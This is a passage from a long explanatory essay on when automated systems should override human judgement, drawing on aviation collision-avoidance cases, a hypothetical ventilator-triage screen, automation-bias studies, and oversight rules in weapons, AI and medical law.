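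The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict. In the cockpit transcript published by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, one crew member says "It says 'climb'" and another says "He is guiding us down". The crew kept descending. All 71 people on the two planes died, according to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

The controller's instruction wasn't foolish in itself. The result depended on what the other plane did:

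| | 757 stays level | 757 follows TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Probably safe | Collision |
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Probably safe | Safe |

Climbing was at least as good for the Tupolev in either case, but its crew couldn't have known this without knowing how the two systems worked together. The controller knew even less, because the 757's crew didn't report their descent until 13 seconds before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe had received an alert about two minutes before the collision, but according to Aviation Safety Network he couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

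The rules were also unclear. A contributor to FlightGlobal argued afterwards that they gave the controller precedence, since TCAS was only a last resort. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, pointed out in a letter after the crash that under its 1997 training objectives, pilots were to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller. The BFU concluded that crews must comply with TCAS at once, because checking with the controller could use up the time they need, and that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere rely on it. This argument differs from the one about track records, because even a controller with better judgement than TCAS could cause a collision if one crew followed him and the other followed TCAS.

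The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* currently requires pilots to follow an instruction from the collision avoidance system immediately, even against a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Until the system issues one, *ACAS Bulletin 22* explains, the controller remains in charge. Everybody can therefore identify when authority shifts, but crews can still fail to follow the rule. In 2011, two planes passed within 50 feet of each other vertically near Bern after one crew began to follow the system and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a Swiss finding that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum.

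### A machine that takes over

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of the plane to protect fighter pilots who are about to hit the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out. According to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014), the software compares the plane's projected path with a digital map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and gives control back to the pilot.

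A Pentagon review found that the rate of these crashes hadn't changed despite numerous ground-warning systems. Pilots turned off systems that gave too many false alarms, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning.

According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), the designers of Auto GCAS ranked three principles in this order: do no harm, don't get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. The order makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and if it annoyed them enough to do so, it would protect nobody. To find out what would annoy pilots, the engineers had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached their own limit. The engineers concluded that the system could take over up to 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment without being a nuisance.

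Auto GCAS therefore rarely overrules anyone's judgement. A pilot who was alert and meant to pull up would normally have done so before the system took over. Two arrows on the pilot's display also move toward each other as the takeover approaches, which gives the pilot warning.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. One of the pilots, from an allied country, had lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports. These counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent. In testing, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according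 to Air Combat Command. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560.

A system like this might be much less welcome elsewhere. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested a version against records of more than 8,000 civil flights. The system prevented 98.5% of simulated crashes but would have intervened needlessly on over 30% of the real flights, especially around airports, where pilots fly close to the ground on purpose.

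### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the plane seemed close to stalling, or losing lift because its nose was too high. The plane had two sensors that measured the nose's angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The software kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots pulled it back up more than 20 times before they lost control and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

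After that crash, Boeing reminded pilots that they could cut the power to the motor MCAS used. An Ethiopian Airlines crew did this in March 2019 after another sensor failed, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that let them do the motor's job by hand. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

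The fault was survivable. A different crew had faced it on the same Lion Air plane the day before the first crash, cut the power to the motor and landed safely.

### When a machine should have authority

The three systems differ in four ways that seem to matter:

| | TCAS | Auto GCAS | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a person to decide | About half a minute at Überlingen | About 1.5 seconds | Several minutes, for a crew that understood the fault |
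| Data | Signals exchanged between the aircraft | Terrain map and flight data, with a margin for error | One sensor, with no check against the other |
| Result of acting by mistake | A needless climb or descent | A needless pull-up | A dive |
| Can the crew recognise and stop it? | Yes, they fly the manoeuvre themselves | Yes, if they are conscious | Not reliably |

Whether a machine should have the final say depends more on what happens when it acts by mistake than on whether its purpose is to avoid harm. MCAS was supposed to prevent a dangerous stall, but it killed people because its remedy was dangerous when nothing was wrong.

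As with the targeting system, how sure the machine has to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a mistaken pull-up does a hundredth of the harm of a crash, pulling up is worthwhile even at a 1% chance of a real emergency. The chance has to be above 50% if a mistaken dive is as bad as the stall it is meant to prevent. Good data makes the estimate of that chance more reliable, and a crew that can stop the machine reduces the harm of a mistake. These thresholds compare acting with doing nothing, but when the pilot has several minutes to respond, the machine has to do better than the pilot would.

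Designers also have to decide what a system does when its data fails. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 pilot, Hsin Po-yi, reported before his plane disappeared that its mission computer had malfunctioned, so he couldn't determine his altitude (FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*). The plane didn't have Auto GCAS, but a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews, in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), that the system couldn't have worked with that computer down, because it uses the computer's data. A system that stops working leaves the pilot no worse off than if he had never had it. MCAS was far worse because it kept acting on bad data.

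### When somebody has to lose

These conditions give little reason to let the hospital's software have the final say over A's ventilator. Fifteen minutes is enough time for a doctor to think. The 4% figure may include patients who died because doctors withdrew support. If the software disconnects A by mistake, he dies, and nobody can reverse the mistake or even recognise it.

The two cases also differ in kind, because Auto GCAS does serious harm only when something goes wrong, while disconnecting A can do serious harm even if the 4% is exactly correct. Auto GCAS also takes over from a fighter pilot to save that same pilot, whereas A alone bears the harm of losing the ventilator and B gets the benefit.

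A defender of automation could reply that some sacrifices have to happen too fast for anyone to deliberate. If a driverless car can't stop in time and must hit either one person or five, refusing to program it for this is also a decision, and may kill more people. That seems right, but the lack of time shows only that somebody has to choose the rule in advance. Neither it nor the accuracy of the brakes and cameras shows which rule is fair to the person who is hit. The people who choose the rule would have to justify it to her, perhaps by showing that she could have agreed to it before anyone knew who would be in the road.

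The same conditions do support letting the hospital's software take some actions without asking. It could call a nurse to ventilate B by hand, reserve the operating theatre's machine and alert the ambulance service. A mistake would usually waste a walk or a phone call at worst, though calling a nurse away from another patient could be more serious. The doctor would still make the decision that can kill somebody, and these steps would give her longer to make it.

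### Fewer options and less responsibility

A person's final say may mean very little if the software decides which options she sees. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how restricting people's options affects their sense of responsibility.

The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. Each time, something went wrong, such as bad weather, and six possible actions appeared. A simulated AI greyed out zero, two, four or five of them, depending on the group, supposedly because it had classified them as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to choose one of the remaining actions or reject them all. In the first nine rounds, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever participants did. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

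People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had understood less and had less to do with causing the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions.

The effect on performance followed the same pattern. People with one action decided faster and were more accurate, but cutting the number from six to two didn't significantly improve accuracy. So the AI's help made a measurable difference only when it left people a single action to accept or reject. They rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between the groups. The paper's abstract reports no difference in ratings of the AI's responsibility either, but its results section reports one between the groups with one action and six.

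Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, provided that they leave a meaningful choice. But nobody had a meaningful choice in the tenth round, since every action led to a crash. People with two or more actions to choose from still felt responsible for the crash. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on being offered a choice, whether or not it could make a difference.

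In the ventilator case, then, a doctor with two buttons may feel just as responsible as one with six, although neither of her buttons would send the patient to the operating theatre. That feeling would reassure the hospital and might trouble her for years, but it isn't evidence that she had any real control. Faas and colleagues warn designers against leaving people "pseudo-choices" to make them feel involved.

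The participants weren't trained operators and no real drone crashed, so professionals might react differently. They could also see the greyed-out actions, whereas the doctor can't see what her screen omits.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

Making people think before they see a recommendation can keep them from simply accepting it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing functions" on 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to give their own answer before seeing an AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. But they still followed some wrong suggestions, and they tended to dislike the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people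 who enjoy effortful thinking.

Committing to an answer first can also make people reject good advice. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step didn't slow them down. Answering first doesn't guarantee independence either. Holbrook's volunteers also answered before the robot did, and most of them still changed their answer when the robot's was different.

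A design can reduce automation bias and still make decisions worse. Suppose the software gives correct advice in 900 of 1,000 cases, and that rejecting correct advice always leads to a mistake. A new screen cuts the share of wrong advice that doctors follow from 60% to 40%, but also cuts the share of correct advice they follow from 95% to 90%. It prevents 20 mistakes and causes 45. The new screen is worth having only if following wrong advice is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. That could easily be true if the advice is to disconnect a patient from life support.

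### Predictions and missing options

Showing uncertainty has limited benefits. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that displaying an AI's confidence in each prediction helped people judge when to trust it, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. They suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. In the ventilator case, adding a margin of error to A's 4% wouldn't fix the more basic problem that the 4% is the wrong estimate. The doctor needs a prediction of what would happen under each course of action, and the screen should show when nobody has a good estimate.

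She also needs to know what the list leaves out, and people are bad at noticing this. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people received a diagram with several major causes missing. They should have attributed about six times as many failures to "all other problems" as people who saw the full diagram did, but they attributed only about twice as many. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. So an "other" button on the doctor's screen probably wouldn't help much. The screen should name the alternatives, including those that nobody has checked yet.

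### Reasons against the recommendation

Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which having software explain its advice didn't reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made the problem worse. An explanation normally supports the recommendation, so it can make a bad recommendation more convincing.

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative that he calls evaluative AI. The software gives people the evidence for and against each possibility they are considering, without recommending one. In a 2024 experiment by Thao Le, Miller and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions with this approach than when they received a recommendation, but they were also slightly more likely to neglect good evidence from the machine.

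Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two other tools. A reflection machine asks questions, such as why the system made its recommendation or what it might have overlooked. A defeater is a warning built into the system that its advice may be wrong, and there are two kinds:

- An undercutting defeater challenges the basis for the advice, for example by pointing out that A's readings date from before a nurse cleared his breathing tube.
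- A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, for example that A's oxygen levels have risen for the past hour.

They think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias, because they confront people with evidence against the advice. For the doctor, though, an undercutting defeater may be more valuable. The 4% would be misleading if it came mostly from patients whose doctors had withdrawn support, even if A's chart contained no sign of recovery.

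Jovchevski and colleagues ran no experiment, and they accept that both tools have drawbacks. Reflection machines need some spare time, so they wouldn't suit a pilot 1.5 seconds from the ground. People may learn to click through the questions without thinking, and too many warnings could overwhelm them or lead them to ignore all warnings. A hospital with a 15-minute limit should probably show one serious doubt and leave the philosophical questions for training.

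### A second person

Requiring a second doctor's approval may add little protection against an AI's mistakes. In a simulated cockpit study by Linda Skitka and colleagues in 2000, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss problems that the automation hadn't flagged. Training people about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

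Two people looking at the same misleading display can easily make the same mistake. The safeguard can also fail when someone speaks up. On the Tupolev, somebody pointed out the instruction to climb, but the plane kept descending. A second doctor would be more useful if she examined A herself and gave her opinion before hearing her colleague's. This takes longer than signing a form, so the hospital should reserve it for withdrawing treatment and let one person start any of the alternatives.

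### The ventilator screen, redesigned

A better screen for the ventilator case would begin working before the doctor looked at it. When B arrives, the software calls a nurse to ventilate her by hand and reserves the operating theatre's machine. The screen shows both patients' condition, with no recommendation, and asks the doctor what she is inclined to do. She answers with one tap and then sees something like this:

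| Course of action | A's chance | B's chance | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilate B by hand and keep looking for a machine | Uncertain: 4 of 10 similar patients survived on support | No estimate | Nurse two minutes away |
| Move B to the operating theatre's ventilator | As above | About 60% if connected within 15 minutes | Free six minutes ago; tap to call |
| Ventilate B by hand until an ambulance can transfer her | As above | No estimate | Bed confirmed; ambulance 20 minutes away |
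| Give A's ventilator to B | None of 90 similar patients survived withdrawal | About 60% if connected within 15 minutes | Second doctor must examine A |
| Add another course of action | | | |

A single warning appears below the table: "Doctors chose which patients to keep on support, so these survival rates may not apply to A." The clock shows how long B's estimate remains valid, and nothing happens to A when the clock reaches zero. The doctor records one short reason whichever course she chooses, so disagreeing with the software is no more work than agreeing with it.

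The redesign takes time, and B may be getting worse. Suppose her chance falls by one percentage point a minute, and looking for another machine takes three minutes. If the doctor gives her A's ventilator immediately, the expected number of survivors is 0.60. If the doctor searches first and disconnects A only if the search fails, the expected number is 0.57 + *f* × *a*, where *f* is the chance of finding a machine and *a* is A's chance if he stays on support. Searching is therefore better when:

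*f* × *a* > 0.03

If A's chance of survival is 4%, the doctor should search only if she is at least 75% likely to find a machine. If it is 40%, a 7.5% chance of finding one is enough. These thresholds are based only on the expected number of survivors, and anyone who thinks A has some claim to keep his ventilator should accept a longer search. Hand ventilation might also slow B's decline, so that searching would reduce B's chance of survival by less. Best of all, the hospital could keep its list of machines up to date, so that the search takes seconds.

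Nobody has tested this screen, and several of its features might work against each other. Asking for the doctor's first impression could make her stick to it, and the longer table could slow her down. The hospital could run drills with the old and new screens and compare how many simulated patients survive. The theatre's ventilator would be free in half of the drills and in use in the other half, so doctors would lose patients by searching too long as well as by never searching. Asking the doctors whether they felt in control would be easier, but their answers might be misleading, since Faas's participants felt responsible for a crash that none of them could have prevented.

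## What do law and military policy require?

No law clearly requires a hospital to build a screen like the redesigned one. The main rules on human oversight mostly give a person the power to approve what a system proposes or to stop it. They seldom give her the power to change the options, which is the power the doctor in the ventilator case needs most.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend another two years on rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The 1980 convention already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend what legal form it should take, according to Anews. The instrument could become a binding protocol or a non-binding document.

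Most members wanted more than this. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to Khaama Press. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries support a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose one. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says some delegations wouldn't even accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate.

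The month before, 163 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The Assembly decides by vote, so campaigners see it as another place to write a treaty. But the countries building the most advanced autonomous weapons could decline to join.

Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that existing law applies in full to these weapons, that they could reduce the harm war does to civilians, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. Austria's delegate replied that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law. The reported use of Lavender supports Austria's point, because an army that gives its officers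 20 seconds per target could still claim that a human is in control.

### What the experts agreed on human control

The experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report covers any weapon that can select and strike targets without human intervention, even if an army chooses to use it with a human in the loop.

The group's chair explained that the report's definition covers a weapon when soldiers give it a category of target, such as tanks, and it finds and chooses the tanks itself. The definition does not apply when soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation for the weapon to attack, because they have chosen the target themselves.

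The wording on human control changed during the talks. The group's draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the last day of the talks, the phrase was apparently "control and human judgment", as Turkey's delegate quoted it in a United Nations transcript. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had urged states that week to attach "human" to both nouns (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2026). The change may matter because a state could argue that the later wording requires only the judgement to be human.

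Docherty also listed what the draft then required under this heading:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether using the weapon is legal and ethical;
- limits on such things as the type of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks;
- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

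The chain of command and the limits let people approve a mission, but not each strike within it. The last item is an off switch. The rule about mission parameters comes closer than most oversight rules to letting people change the options, but it only prevents the machine from changing them. Even a commander with the power to change the options might lack the time or information to use it.

Some of this detail may not have survived. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) accuses Russia and the United States, among others, of weakening it. The chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he did so because some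 delegations thought "shall" implied a treaty and "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. The rule about mission parameters seems to have remained. Turkey stated for the record that it would still let a weapon navigate or protect itself within limits a person had authorised.

Turkey added that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control. If other states read them the same way, the report does little more than restate existing law, which forbids attacks on civilians and requires precautions to protect them.

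The International Committee of the Red Cross supported the draft as a basis for a treaty but wanted two more rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon with the bus on its target list could destroy it after it has returned to civilian use, whereas a tank is very unlikely to have become a civilian object. These rules wouldn't give operators any new power, but they would take the hardest judgements away from the machine. That may protect more people than an off switch that operators don't have time to use.

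### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. American officials told the Geneva experts in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgement depends on the weapon, the type of warfare and the circumstances. They also said that judgement over the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon and can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon into an area where she has good reason to expect only enemy vehicles may have exercised enough judgement, even though she never sees the vehicle it hits.

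The directive mainly regulates what happens before a weapon reaches its operator. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they are fielded, and must consider, among other things, how reliable the weapon is in realistic conditions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks under the supervision of operators who can stop them. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off.

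The directive therefore gives senior officials the power to approve a type of weapon, commanders the power to approve its use, and operators some power to stop it, but it doesn't necessarily give anyone the power to approve a particular killing.

The 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgement and added a requirement to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. Congress has since required the department to report any further change within 30 days, but the department doesn't need Congress's permission to make one.

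### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 showed how much it can matter who sets such limits. The American company Anthropic was supplying its AI model Claude to the Department of Defense under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He didn't oppose such weapons in principle, and said they might one day prove critical to national defence. The department replied that it didn't want to use AI for weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance, which it said was illegal anyway. It objected to a private company dictating how the armed forces make operational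 decisions.

In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled who should decide how the military uses AI.

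If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about autonomous weapons than about who could enforce the limit. The department has a good point that voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and that a commander can't accept a company withdrawing her software during an operation. But "all lawful purposes" is a weak safeguard when no treaty specifically covers these weapons and the department can rewrite its own directive. Anthropic was in effect claiming a veto over a whole category of use. The people exercising such a veto have to do so in advance, and they know how often the model makes mistakes but may know very little about a particular battle.

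### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check whether either country complies.

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted in favour and 44 abstained. Nine voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

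A promise about the decision to launch covers much less than a demand about the whole system. As long as a president gave the final order, a country could keep the Lima promise even if it used software to replace an officer like Petrov, who only had to report whether a warning was real. The president would be in much the same position as the doctor with two buttons, with a few minutes to act on a warning that nobody had questioned.

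### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for emergency patient triage. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

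The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is an unusual requirement in a law. This may not help much, since training didn't reliably protect Skitka's cockpit crews or the doctors in Pakistan. A hospital could also easily meet the requirement on paper by putting a warning about automation bias on the doctor's screen while leaving the two buttons and the countdown unchanged.

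The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, which gives them a power to approve. The EU or a member state can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if it considers the check disproportionate, although a false match could do the most damage in those settings. The article doesn't require a second person before a doctor disconnects A.

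These duties don't yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Software that estimates a patient's chance of survival is probably a medical device, so the later date may apply to the hospital.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are tighter for decisions based on health data.

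European data protection authorities have said that an organisation can't avoid these rules just by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA answered that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would be answerable for the score, because the bank couldn't explain it and SCHUFA wouldn't have decided anything.

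The reasoning fits the ventilator case well. If 95 of 100 doctors press the recommended button, they are presumably drawing strongly on the 4% estimate, and a court might treat that estimate as the decision about A even though a doctor disconnects him. In that case, the doctor's signature wouldn't be enough to satisfy Article 22. The hospital would need a legal basis for letting the software decide, or evidence that its doctors make their own judgments.

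The remedy suits a loan applicant better than it suits A. She can write to the agency, and a further judgment in February 2025 entitles her to an intelligible account of how the agency used her data to reach the result. A is unconscious and may be dead before anyone contests his score. The law gives him a kind of veto and a chance to put forward facts the software missed, but someone at the bedside has to use them for him.

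### Who is liable in medicine?

The doctor is usually the first person a family sues. In the United States, she is negligent if she gave worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have given and this injured the patient. "The software recommended it" isn't a defence in itself. In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this implies for doctors who use AI:

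| What the software recommends | Doctor follows it and the patient is harmed | Doctor rejects it and the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The usual treatment | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| An unusual treatment | Probably liable | Probably not liable |

A doctor's liability depends on what other doctors normally do rather than on whether the software was right, so her safest course is to use the software to confirm what she would have done anyway. That protects patients from strange advice but loses the software's benefit when it detects something most doctors would miss. The safest course will change if following the software becomes the usual practice, because rejecting it will then be the risky choice.

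Jurors may be more likely to blame a doctor who overrides an AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge an imaginary radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and about 73% did when the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that flagged the bleed. The participants knew that the radiologist had been wrong. Radiologists don't get sued for overriding a false alarm, so the lawsuits doctors hear about will mostly involve overrides that went wrong.

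If the doctor keeps A on the ventilator against the software's advice and B dies, B's family can show that the software recommended saving B. If the doctor follows the advice and disconnects A, A's family will have trouble proving that he would have lived, because the software predicted his death and his death seems to confirm the prediction. A doctor who fears being sued therefore has a reason to follow the recommendation. Her power to reject it would be more useful if a rule let her record her reason for refusing and treated a sensible reason as strong evidence of good care.

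Families can also sue the hospital, for example if it bought software without testing it or trained its staff badly. Suing the developer has been harder, partly because courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. A new EU directive on product liability counts software, including AI, as a product if it is sold from 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the defect is too technically complex to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person has shown that it is likely. The 4% figure might count as defective if, without telling anyone, the developers included patients whose doctors had withdrawn support.

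### Algorithms that deny care

American rules are more specific about insurers. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, and about half of its members are insured through private companies such as UnitedHealthcare. Since 2024, these companies have had to decide whether care is medically necessary based on each patient's circumstances, including medical history and the doctor's recommendations. Before a company refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

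The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 how this applies to algorithms. A company may use one to help make a decision, but it must base the decision on the patient's own data rather than on a large set of other people's. The agency's example closely resembles the allegations about nH Predict. Software may predict how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility, but the company can't end his care on the predicted day without first reassessing his condition.

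The reviewer therefore has the power to approve or block a denial. She also has a duty to look beyond the prediction, which Article 14 doesn't clearly require. But the rule doesn't limit her caseload or protect her if she disagrees with the prediction too often. A company that disciplined staff for departing from the forecast by more than 1% could still have a qualified professional review every denial.

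Since January 2026, Medicare has been testing algorithms in the part of the programme that it runs itself. In six states, technology companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments, such as some nerve stimulators, are necessary before Medicare pays for them. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. Medicare gives the companies a share of the money their reviews save, so the clinician works for a company that earns more when she refuses.
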